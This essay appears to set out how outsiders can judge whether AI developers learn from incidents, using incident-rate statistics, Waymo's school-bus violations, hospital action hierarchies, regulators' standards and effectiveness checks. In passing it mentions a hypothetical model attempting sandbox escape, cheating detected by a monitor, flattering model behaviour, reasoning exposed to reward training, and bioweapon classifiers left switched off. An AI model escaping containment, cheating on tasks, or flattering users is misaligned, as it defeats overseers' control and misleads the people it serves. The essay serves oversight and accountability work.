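An exposure in a model that Anthropic began to train well after April 2026 would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic had publicly described the technical error by then, so an assessor could define the failure as the missing safeguard and would have little doubt about the order of events. A later model with no reported exposure would count in Anthropic's favour only if the company showed that it had looked for one, for instance by publishing how many training tasks it had tested and how. The same standard applies to OpenAI, which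 Redwood praises for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward signal. Redwood's evidence is that OpenAI's models readily describe their intention to misbehave and that some OpenAI staff reportedly work hard to protect the reasoning. This evidence is encouraging but could not rule out an exposure as small as the first one in Opus 4.6.

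## Testing whether incidents have become rarer

Once an assessor has decided which later incidents repeat the original failure, they can check whether those incidents became less frequent after the fix. This requires knowing how much the system was used as well as how many incidents occurred. Suppose the email assistant leaked data six times in the half-year before a fix and six times in the half-year after it. Each email became half as likely to cause a leak if the assistant received twice as many in the second period, but twice as likely if clients left and it received only half as many.

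Testing whether incidents have become rarer requires a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by *exposure*, the number of opportunities for an incident, such as runs, conversations or miles. The best unit of exposure covers only situations in which the failure could happen. An agent with no internet connection cannot break into an outside company's systems, so a developer that adds ten million offline runs to its total will report a lower rate of break-ins without being any safer. Outsiders often have to estimate exposure from user numbers or fleet sizes, and should check whether their conclusion holds for both a high and a low estimate.

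### Comparing the periods before and after a fix

Take a developer with 6 incidents in 3 million runs before a fix and 2 in 2 million after it. The rate has halved, from two per million runs to one. To see how easily luck could produce that, assume that the fix did nothing. Two-fifths of the runs came after the fix, so each of the eight incidents had a 40% chance of falling there. The chance that two or fewer did so is the chance of getting at most two heads from eight tosses of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time:

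0.6^8 + 8 × 0.4 × 0.6^7 + 28 × 0.4^2 × 0.6^6 ≈ 0.017 + 0.090 + 0.209 ≈ 0.32

A developer that had changed nothing would therefore look at least this much better about one time in three. The 95% interval for the new rate runs from about 5% of the old rate to 2.8 times it, so the fix may have removed nearly all of the risk, or the risk may have almost tripled. With five times as much data and the same two rates (30 incidents in 15 million runs, then 10 in 10 million), a drop at least this large would happen by luck only about 3.5% of the time.

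The same data can also give a likelihood ratio. If the rate halved, the chance that exactly two of the eight incidents would follow the fix is 0.31, compared with 0.21 if the rate stayed the same, which gives a ratio of 1.5 in favour of a halved rate. If an assessor treats a halved rate as effective learning and an unchanged rate as insufficient change, this ratio raises a 20% prior for effective learning to 27% and a 50% prior to 60%. Researchers often dismiss any result whose probability by luck is above 0.05, but an assessor will seldom have enough incidents to meet that standard and would do better to give weak evidence a small weight.

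These calculations treat incidents as independent, but AI incidents often aren't. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one bad release can cause a dozen incidents in a week. If the six incidents before the fix all came from two bad releases, they are closer to two observations than to six, and the drop is even weaker evidence.

### A clean record after the fix

If no incidents have occurred since the fix, the assessor can still put an upper limit on the rate. When the true rate is r per run, the chance of no incidents in n runs is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) and drops to 5% when rn is about 3. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. For example, it takes three million runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million.

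The developer in the example had two incidents per million runs before its fix. Even if the fix were useless, the developer would have a 13.5% chance (e^−2) of completing the next million runs without an incident. An announcement of "no incidents since the fix" therefore means little without the number of incidents expected over the same period at the old rate. The rule also assumes that someone notices every incident. If people notice only half, the developer needs six million apparently clean runs instead of three million.

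### A trend across many small changes

Developers often make dozens of small changes over a year, which leaves no single date to divide the record. Reliability engineers use a model for this that Larry Crow developed at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) in the 1970s. In the *Crow-AMSAA model*, the expected number of incidents up to time t is

N(t) = λt^β

Here λ sets the overall level of the incident rate. Incidents arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, become rarer if β is below 1, and become more frequent if β is above 1.

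Suppose incidents happened in months 1, 2, 4 and 7 of a 12-month record. The gaps are getting longer, which looks like improvement. To estimate β, divide the number of incidents by the sum of ln(12/t) over the four dates:

β ≈ 4 / (2.48 + 1.79 + 1.10 + 0.54) ≈ 0.68

This puts the current rate at about 0.23 incidents a month, against an average of 0.33 for the year. But the 95% interval for β runs from roughly 0.18 to 1.48, which includes 1. Four incidents are too few to distinguish a real improvement from chance differences in spacing.

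The calculation so far measures time in months, which is right only if the system was used at a steady rate. Suppose instead that the number of runs per month rose linearly from near zero, so that the total number of runs grew with the square of time. Replacing months with cumulative runs doubles every logarithm in the sum and halves the estimate of β to 0.34, with an interval of about 0.09 to 0.74. The same four incidents are now good evidence of improvement, because the later months contained far more runs in which an incident could have happened.

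### Regression to the mean

People usually demand a fix after an unusually bad period, which is likely to be followed by a better one whatever anyone does. This is *regression to the mean*. A developer whose systems cause an average of two incidents a quarter will have five or more in about one quarter out of 19 by chance. If press coverage of a quarter with five incidents leads the developer to announce changes, it can expect two incidents the next quarter, a 60% fall, even if the changes do nothing. Road engineers have the same problem when they judge the effect of a speed camera installed where several crashes have just happened.

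Choosing which developer to assess can introduce the same error. Among 20 developers with identical records, about one will have such a quarter at any given time, and outsiders are most likely to assess that one. To guard against this, the assessor can leave out the cluster of incidents that prompted the fix and use a longer period as the baseline. If the four quarters before the bad one had 1, 3, 2 and 2 incidents, a return to two after the fix is not an improvement.

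### Detection, severity and capability

Better detection can hide a fall in the number of incidents. If the true number falls from 100 to 50 while the detection rate rises from 20% to 80%, the number detected doubles from 20 to 40. A developer whose detected incidents have doubled must show that its detection rate more than doubled before it can claim improvement.

Comparing two independent searches can show roughly what share of incidents is detected. Suppose a developer's staff find 20 incidents and outside researchers find 10, five of which the staff had also found. The staff caught half of what the researchers found, and if they caught half of all incidents, the total is about 40. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both groups to find. Repeating the exercise each year would show how much of a rise in reports comes from better detection.

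Frequency can also fall while the harm grows. A developer might have 20 incidents one year, 2 of them severe, and 8 the next, 3 of them severe, with the same exposure. The fall in the total is unlikely to be luck, since the probability of a fall at least this large would be about 0.018 if the underlying rate had not changed. But the developer may have removed only the trivial failures, and the severe incidents are too few to show whether their rate changed. An assessor should define severity before looking at the incidents and test the severe ones separately, though there will seldom be enough of them for a firm conclusion. A total can combine very different events. The City of Austin's log of self-driving cars lists 230 problems since 2023, from blocked traffic to collisions, but the city recorded only two collisions in 2024 (Texas Tribune, 2026).

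Rising capability is harder to deal with. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox in 1 of every 10,000 runs and the safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, which gives one escape per million runs. Its more capable successor tries in 5 of every 10,000 runs, and better safeguards stop 99.6% of the attempts, which gives two escapes per million. Without the engineers' improvements there would have been five, but the public still faces twice the risk it did before. The company as a whole has therefore not changed enough, since it also chose to build and run the more capable model. The assessor should still report the share of attempts stopped, because it shows which part of the company needs to do more.

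### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its trouble with school buses is a good case for these tests because one school district's cameras have recorded it in much the same way before and after the fix. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove round it while children were getting off nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice of that investigation, describes earlier incidents as very likely, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

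Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted what others on the road intended to do, so it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car drive on to clear the way. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that made waiting for the bus take priority. It filed a formal recall on 10 December.

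The boundary for a before-and-after test is 17 November, when the installation of the new software was complete. The recall date is too late, because the cars already had the software by then. The start of the installation is too early, because some cars were still running the old software. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) alleges 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) dates the last of the 19 to no later than 14 November, before the installation was finished. The five violations are therefore evidence against Waymo's assurance, but not against the completed fix.

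Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reports another violation on 1 December, when the bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, and a later opinion piece by the speaker Jim Harris, School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* (2026), gives 25 by 10 February. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further violation on 25 March.

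The table compares these totals with the 19 violations in roughly 13 school weeks before the fix was complete, or 1.5 a week. Weeks are a crude measure of exposure, and the week counts are estimates that leave out holidays. The last column uses the same calculation as the eight-incident example.

| Austin, from 17 November 2025 to | School weeks | Violations | Per week | Chance of so few if the rate had not changed |
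|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2026 | 6 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 10 February 2026 | 9 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 31 March 2026 | 15 | At least 7 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

In mid-January, the district could reasonably say that the fix had not solved the problem, and Waymo could not show that the fix had helped. By the end of March, the fall in violations was hard to explain by chance. If the count missed three violations between February and March, the last figure rises to 0.03. If the assessor leaves out the installation period and its five violations, the figure is 0.02. Either would still be fairly strong evidence that the fall was not due to chance. However, the cars share their software, so their violations are not fully independent, and all these probabilities should be somewhat higher.

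Regression to the mean is a smaller worry than usual because the Austin district did not choose a bad period to count. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* explains that an incident in Atlanta prompted the district to review its own recordings, and the district counted from the first day of term. But if Waymo is right about the cause, its own software release made the whole autumn unusually bad. The drop in incidents would then mean that Waymo had removed a new fault, not that its cars had become safer around buses than they were a year earlier. Phil Koopman, a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, Waymo's millions of earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how this software would behave.

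### How often Waymo's cars meet a school bus

Exposure probably rose over the same months. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026), submitted to the Senate by Waymo's chief safety officer, put the total at nearly 200 million by February 2026, an average of more than three million miles a week between those dates. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, and a Waymo recall for a different fault covered 3,791 in 2026. If the Austin fleet grew too, violations per mile fell by more than the table suggests. Waymo also refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, so the count did not fall for that reason.

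Violations per mile is still a poor measure here, because a car can only pass a stopped school bus if it encounters one. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running at each incident. With those two answers, anyone could calculate violations per encounter before and after the fix.

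Detection was fairly steady in Austin, where the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Elsewhere, detection depended on someone happening to film a car, as Koopman says of Atlanta. Los Angeles schools told Education Week (2026) that they had no documented violations, but this is weak evidence about Waymo's driving there unless the buses had similar cameras.

### The later violations and the federal agencies

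The recall addressed only one of at least two causes. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations either had another cause or had not led to a citation that Waymo linked to the defect. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January that had a different cause. The car correctly stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

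This error differs from the one in the recall, but it looks like a repeat of the same missing safeguard, because in both cases the car could set off again while the stop arms were still out. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistants at stopped buses five weeks earlier, so the company had reason to check before January whether remote assistance could lead to this failure.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but they may still have become rarer. If NHTSA's data run up to November 2026, about 36 of the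 49 school weeks came after the fix, so 73% of the incidents would fall in that period if the weekly rate had not changed. If only just over half did, the rate fell by almost two-thirds, but if 90% did, it more than tripled. If the data stop at the end of March, the periods before and after the fix are about equally long, and even a bare majority after the fix would mean that the rate had hardly fallen.

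Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which of these is right, because the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). In Austin most of the recorded violations came before the fix, so NHTSA's count probably includes many incidents from other cities, or ones that never led to a citation. Some of the difference may also come from better detection, because the agency had been demanding reports from Waymo since December.

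### Waymo's account

Waymo defends its record partly by comparing its cars with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than people at handling school buses. Human drivers set a low standard. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and Harris counts 8,000 illegal passes by all drivers in Austin between mid-August and 10 February.

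The comparison depends heavily on the unit of exposure. Waymo's 25 violations are a tiny share of all 8,000. Harris divides by vehicles instead and finds one violation for every four Waymo cars, against one for every 263 ordinary vehicles, which makes Waymo about 65 times worse. But robotaxis are on the road for much of the day. NHTSA's figures imply that each drives about 1,000 miles a week, roughly four times the American average, so Waymo is about 16 times worse per mile. Most of the 25 violations also came before the fix. Counting only the later ones makes Waymo about nine times worse, close to Koopman's rough estimate that its record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Even nine may be too high, because many of the 2.1 million vehicles in Harris's figure belong to people in the suburbs who seldom meet an Austin school bus. But Waymo's claim would have been true that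 winter only if the estimate were too high by a factor of nine.

Waymo's overall safety record, including whether it drives better than people, is a separate matter from whether it learned from this failure. Peña told the Senate that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance, and did not mention school buses. That figure is relevant to severity, and Waymo says none of the violations covered by the recall caused a collision. But it isn't evidence that the fix worked, because the violations were near misses, which crash statistics leave out. In one especially close case, according to the district's lawyers, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 incident, not one of the school bus violations, in which a Waymo car struck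 and injured a child near a school.

Waymo's best evidence is more recent. In November 2026 it said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as Bot Mutiny reports. If that is complete, Austin's cameras have run for about 21 school weeks without a citation. By the rule of three, the rate there is below 0.14 a week, less than a tenth of what it was in the autumn of 2025. This bound is slightly too low, because the company starts the count just after its last citation. Counting from 17 November 2025 instead gives at least seven violations in 36 weeks, or about 0.2 a week, still a fall of more than 80%. Much of that fall may be due to changes Waymo made after the recall. Harris, for example, mentions another software update later in December, after Waymo had tested two of its cars with the district's buses in a parking lot.

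Over the full year, the Austin record therefore favours effective learning, although insufficient change better described Waymo's fix in January. Taken at face value, the numbers would justify a large likelihood ratio, but they come from one city, the only evidence for the fall since March is Waymo's own statement, and NHTSA may hold figures that support the opposite conclusion. A ratio of about 3 seems reasonable for now, which would raise a 20% prior to 43% and a 50% prior to 75%. Monthly figures for violations and bus encounters in every city would justify a much larger change, up or down.

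## Grading the corrective actions

The Austin record took about a year to favour Waymo. Customers and regulators usually have to decide much sooner whether to trust a fix, when they have little more than the developer's description of what it changed. An assessor can grade that description before any results arrive. Hospitals have a method for ranking fixes, and regulators in older industries have written down what they accept.

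### Strong and weak actions

Hospitals grade fixes with the *action hierarchy*, which ranks them by how far they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it in 2001 from a ranking long used in workplace safety. It is now best known from the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a guide to investigating medical accidents.

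A strong action makes the error hard to commit. One of the guide's examples is tubing whose connectors fit only the right equipment, so nobody can attach an intravenous line to the wrong machine. Intermediate actions help people get it right, as when two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently or a computer warns of a dangerous combination of drugs. Weak actions include training, warning labels, new policies and having one person check another's calculations. The Foundation accepts that weak actions are often necessary, but asks for at least one strong or intermediate action in every review. It reasons that if a well-trained nurse made the error, other nurses in the same circumstances can make it too. Retraining that nurse doesn't stop the others from making it, and staff who remember the accident eventually leave.

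| Strength | In a hospital | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Connectors that fit only the right equipment | A test environment with no connection to the internet |
| Intermediate | An alert about interacting drugs | An alert when an agent contacts an unfamiliar address |
| Weak | An instruction to check the drip every two hours | An instruction to check the network settings before each test |

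The hierarchy needs some adjustment for AI. It classes software changes as intermediate, but nearly every fix at an AI developer is a software change. An assessor can better grade these fixes by what happens when someone forgets a safety rule. Software that stops the action is strong, and software that only warns is intermediate. An extra line in a system prompt is closer to a reminder, because the model will usually follow it but nothing stops the model when it doesn't. The hierarchy also counts "tangible involvement by leadership" as strong, but an assessor should grade it lower because a chief executive's attention depends on people more than a checklist does.

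### How often organisations choose weak actions

Hospitals often choose weak actions even after their worst accidents. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) graded the 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations of very serious events in the Australian state of Victoria. It rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the investigations produced no strong recommendation. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 investigations at an American teaching hospital, where training was the most common solution and several types of event recurred despite repeated investigations. An AI developer that responds to a failure with training and a new policy is doing much the same as these hospitals, so its response is weak evidence of bad faith.

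The evidence that strong actions work better is weaker than the hierarchy's popularity suggests. The guide lists bar codes for medication as part of a strong action, and Poon and colleagues (2010) tested them at a Boston hospital by observing about 14,000 doses. Errors unrelated to timing affected 11.5% of doses on units without the system and 6.8% on units with it. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on double checking and found too little evidence to conclude that a second check reduces medication errors. Both results fit the ranking, but neither study compared a strong fix with a weak one for the same failure.

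The bar codes also failed to prevent more than half of the errors. Koppel and colleagues (2008) found that nurses elsewhere had 15 ways of working around such systems, including scanning spare copies of a patient's bar code away from the bedside. Engineers under deadline pressure may similarly bypass a safeguard that delays their work, so an assessor should ask who can switch it off and whether doing so leaves a record.

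### What regulators accept

American nuclear regulations set the most demanding standard. Criterion XVI of the quality rules for power plants, reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires operators to correct any failure promptly. If the failure is significant, they must also determine its cause, take action "to preclude repetition", and report the cause and the action to management. The operator makes the first judgement about cause and significance, but the same rules require quality staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule, and bar auditors from having direct responsibility for the area they audit.

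Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then review the operator's records. If a problem has recurred, they have reason to ask whether the earlier corrective action met the standard, and they can cite the operator for a violation. Suppliers can also receive notices under Criterion XVI. The NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists 2024 inspections of Westinghouse and another supplier that led to such notices.

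Inspections have become lighter, though the rule's wording hasn't changed. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the team inspection of corrective action will now happen every three years, with two inspectors instead of four. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* also proposes a voluntary alternative to the quality rules, with requirements that vary with risk. An AI law that copied the phrase "preclude repetition" would achieve little without inspectors to check compliance.

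Makers of medical devices also judge their own fixes first, but they must show that the fixes work. Until 2 February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required them to verify or validate each corrective action to make sure it worked and did not "adversely affect the finished device". They also had to use statistics, where necessary, to detect recurring problems. A new regulation then replaced these rules with an international standard, ISO 13485, which has similar requirements. Manufacturers must eliminate the cause of a failure so that it does not recur, act without undue delay, check that the fix does no harm and review whether it worked. A larger change is that FDA inspectors can now read internal audits and management reviews, which the old rules generally shielded from them. If a problem recurs, inspectors can see what the company's auditors had told its managers. The agency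 can then issue a warning letter or ask a court to stop production.

The requirement to check for harm suits AI well because a change to a model can easily cause a new problem. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it refuse harmless ones.

In transport, an outside body judges whether a response is good enough. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board sends recommendations to regulators, companies and others, and classifies each reply. According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, it closes a recommendation as "acceptable action" only when the response shows that the recipient has completed action that complies with it. If the recipient has a suitable plan but hasn't completed it, the status is "open, acceptable response". If the recipient disagrees or moves too slowly, the NTSB can mark the response unacceptable and keep the recommendation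 open. It closes the recommendation as "unacceptable action" when it has no more evidence to offer and thinks further discussion would be futile. The recipient can propose another way to meet the same goal. The NTSB also asks for progress updates at least once a year, according to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

A later accident can change these grades. In its report on the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, which killed 50 people, the NTSB reclassified at least six earlier recommendations as unacceptable and replaced four of them with new ones. The NTSB cannot force anyone to comply, so an unacceptable grade works mainly by embarrassing the recipient. An acceptable grade shows that the recipient acted, but not that accidents became rarer.

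The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, accepts a planned action only if the recipient of its recommendation supplies a written timetable, and it treats 270 days without a response as unacceptable. No comparable body grades AI developers' fixes, although GovAI has proposed requiring developers to plan fixes and check that they carry them out. An outside assessor can still adopt the Board's practice of treating a promised fix as open until there is evidence that it is complete.

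### A grading scale for AI developers

The hierarchy and the regulations suggest five questions about any corrective action. Each earns 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address the stated cause? | It changes only the visible symptom, or something unrelated | It reduces the cause or contains its effects | It removes the cause |
| Does it depend on people remembering? | Entirely | Software or a colleague prompts them | It works even if everyone forgets |
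| Does it cover similar systems? | Only the one that failed | Some of them | All of them, or the developer justifies each exception |
| Does it have an owner and a deadline? | Neither | One of the two | A named person with authority to act, and a date |
| Is there a test it could fail? | None | A check that the action took place | A measure of the risk, with a pass mark and date set in advance |

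An action that scores 8 to 10 in total is strong, 5 to 7 is intermediate, and anything lower is weak. An action that scores zero on either of the first two questions is weak whatever its total, because a deadline and a good test cannot make up for a fix that doesn't address the cause or that depends entirely on people's memory.

The fourth question is based on the Foundation's rule that a committee cannot own an action, because shared responsibility makes it less likely that anyone will carry the action out. The fifth is based on the Foundation's distinction between process measures, which confirm that an action happened, and outcome measures, which show whether it worked. In the Foundation's example of a new hand-gel system, the process measure is whether staff clean their hands in 95% of 100 observed encounters with patients, and the outcome measure is a 20% fall in the infections that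 staff pass on. A developer that reports only how many employees completed a training course has supplied a process measure.

To see the scale at work, suppose a developer discovers that it trained a model on questions from its own safety test, which made the model's good score meaningless. It says the cause was that nobody compared new training data with the test questions. It could respond in four ways:

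- **Reminder:** a manager emails the data team that day and asks them to make the comparison in future.
- **Automatic block:** by 30 June, a named engineer will install software that makes the comparison and refuses to start a large training run if it finds a match. Each month a colleague will plant marked test questions in the data, and the block must stop every affected run.
- **New committee:** senior staff will meet monthly from June to discuss data quality across all models.
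- **Rewritten policy:** from 1 July, staff must make the comparison for every model and sign a form. The head of data is responsible, and auditors will count the forms.

| Action | Cause | Memory | Similar systems | Owner and deadline | Test | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Weak |
| Automatic block | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Strong |
| New committee | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Weak |
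| Rewritten policy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Weak |

The block loses a point because it does not cover smaller training runs, where the same mistake could happen. Waymo's school-bus update was also incomplete because it did not cover mistakes by remote assistants.

The policy scores enough points for an intermediate grade, but it is weak because it depends entirely on people remembering it. It may still be necessary, because staff can ignore an automatic warning if no rule requires them to stop, as might have happened with Claude Opus 4. The committee might also be useful if it orders someone to build the block, but the points would then go to the block.

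An assessor should grade the whole response by the best action for each cause. Averaging the scores would lower a developer's grade for adding a harmless reminder to a strong fix, and summing them would let five reminders outscore one strong fix. If the developer hasn't published a detail, such as the name of an action's owner, the assessor should calculate the total with and without the points for that detail and report the range.

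A strong grade on paper should carry only a modest likelihood ratio, because a developer can describe a block that it never builds. Suppose 60 out of 100 developers that had learned effectively would announce at least one strong action within three months, compared with 30 out of 100 of those whose changes were insufficient. Announcing a strong action then has a ratio of 2 in favour of effective learning, which raises a 20% prior to 33% and a 50% prior to 67%. On the same guesses, announcing none has a ratio of 1.75 in favour of insufficient change, which lowers those priors to about 13% and 36%. Larger updates to the estimate should wait for tests made after the fix.

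### When nobody knows the cause

Some AI researchers would object that this scale suits valves and connectors better than neural networks. An engineer can take a failed valve apart, but often nobody can explain why a model behaved as it did, and training that removes a behaviour in one setting may leave it in another. Wei and Heim (2026) lend this objection some support in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observing that security flaws can often be patched while safety failures may be harder to fix in the model itself, and that the field has no agreed methods for investigating incidents. Developers might invent a root cause if they could get credit only by finding and removing one.

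The objection applies to fewer failures than it seems to. xAI's unreviewed prompt changes and the exposure of Claude's reasoning to reward code came from ordinary software and working practices, which engineers know how to investigate. The automatic block in the invented case also doesn't require a theory of how the model thinks.

When a failure does originate inside the model, a developer can put a barrier around it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, without being sure of the cause. That was only a correction, since it did nothing to prevent the same problem in the next update. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. This is a corrective action, and it works even when the cause is unknown, provided that the tests detect the problem and managers act on the result.

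An unexplained failure should stay open, as a series of Boeing 737 accidents shows. In March 1991 a 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board, and the National Transportation Safety Board could not determine why. In 1994 another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in a similar way, killing 132. After a third crew survived a similar loss of control in 1996, investigators concluded that a jammed valve had probably moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' commands. In 2001 the Board revised its finding on the first crash. Nobody had to overturn a false explanation first, because the Board had published its uncertainty instead of settling on a convenient cause such as pilot error.

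A developer that hasn't found the root cause can still publish the causes it considered and the experiments that ruled some of them out. It can measure how often the failure occurs under stated conditions, as a baseline for later tests. It can also restrict what the model may do until it knows more, and state in advance what result would make it withdraw the model. If this response has an owner and a deadline, it could score 8 or 9. It would lose a point on the first question because it contains the failure without removing the cause. The grade should expire when the developer releases a more capable model, because the same restrictions may not contain the failure in that model.

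## Checking that a fix is in place and works

A grade based on a developer's description assumes that the developer builds what it describes. Checking the fix afterward means finding out whether the developer adopted the measure, whether the measure covers everything it should, and whether it lowers the risk. Developers often answer the question about risk by saying that they adopted the measure. For example, a company may be asked whether its product is safer and reply that it has deployed a new filter.

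Suppose the company behind the email assistant installs software that inspects files before they leave a client's control. The company has adopted the measure once the software is running. Coverage depends on whether the software also inspects files that leave through shared folders, calendar invitations and chat. Measuring the effect requires counting how many confidential files still get out. If the software inspects 80% of outgoing files and stops 90% of the leaks among them, and leaks are equally common on every route, it prevents 72% of all leaks, but a company that tested it only on email would report 90%.

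### Designing an effectiveness check

An *effectiveness check* is a planned test of whether a corrective action works, run after the action is in place. Whoever runs the check should choose the measure, the pass mark and the date before seeing any results.

In the invented case, testers could plant 100 confidential files in dummy accounts before the fix and find that the assistant leaks 10. The company then announces that it will repeat the test with 100 new files on 1 September, and that the fix passes if at most two leak. The chance of passing depends on the true leak rate after the fix.

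| True leak rate after the fix | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.2% |
| 5% (halved) | 12% |
| 1% (cut by nine-tenths) | 92% |

A pass is therefore about eight times as likely after a tenfold reduction as after a halving. If the assessor counts a tenfold reduction as effective learning and a halving as insufficient change, a pass raises a 20% prior probability of effective learning to 66%, and a 50% prior to 89%. Announcing a strong action had a likelihood ratio of only 2.

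These figures hold only if the planted files resemble the ones that clients will send. The March leak involved two patients with similar names, and a fix that only spotted similar names would pass a test full of them. The test needs cases that depend on the same safeguard but look different, such as a payroll spreadsheet in a shared folder, and someone who did not build the fix should write them. It also needs harmless files with their own pass mark, since software that blocked every file would otherwise pass.

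Testers should run the old version alongside the new one, because a test that the old version also passes is too easy. They also need to know how many failures their own tools miss. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated this for a cheating monitor by running the monitor on examples that people had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The company should repeat the whole check some months later and whenever it replaces the model.

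### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

Anthropic runs classifiers that block conversations which could help someone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, and from then on it could truthfully have told an outsider that they were in place. But until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reports about 133 million unprotected exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Outside vendors had vetted those people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped a would-be attacker.

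A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the logging. A gap this large could last so long because the logs were missing. Anyone who searched the classifiers' records for dangerous conversations would have found none from these platforms, whether or not the contractors had asked dangerous questions.

To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both good and bad purposes, and the company considers it very unlikely that the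 gap raised the real-world risk. These findings are less reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed risky conversations, and reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would help to check that.

Anthropic also corrected its February risk report, which had not considered these platforms. That report rated the risk from Anthropic's models as very low, and the company now says it was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is from a security perspective, identifies the category as chemical and biological weapons of known types. Anthropic also concluded that other similar gaps it does not know about are now more likely. This inference is sound, because a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months is evidence about how well the company finds gaps.

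The contractors' platforms had another weakness. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which is a good response time, but it relied on someone outside the company to notice the problem.

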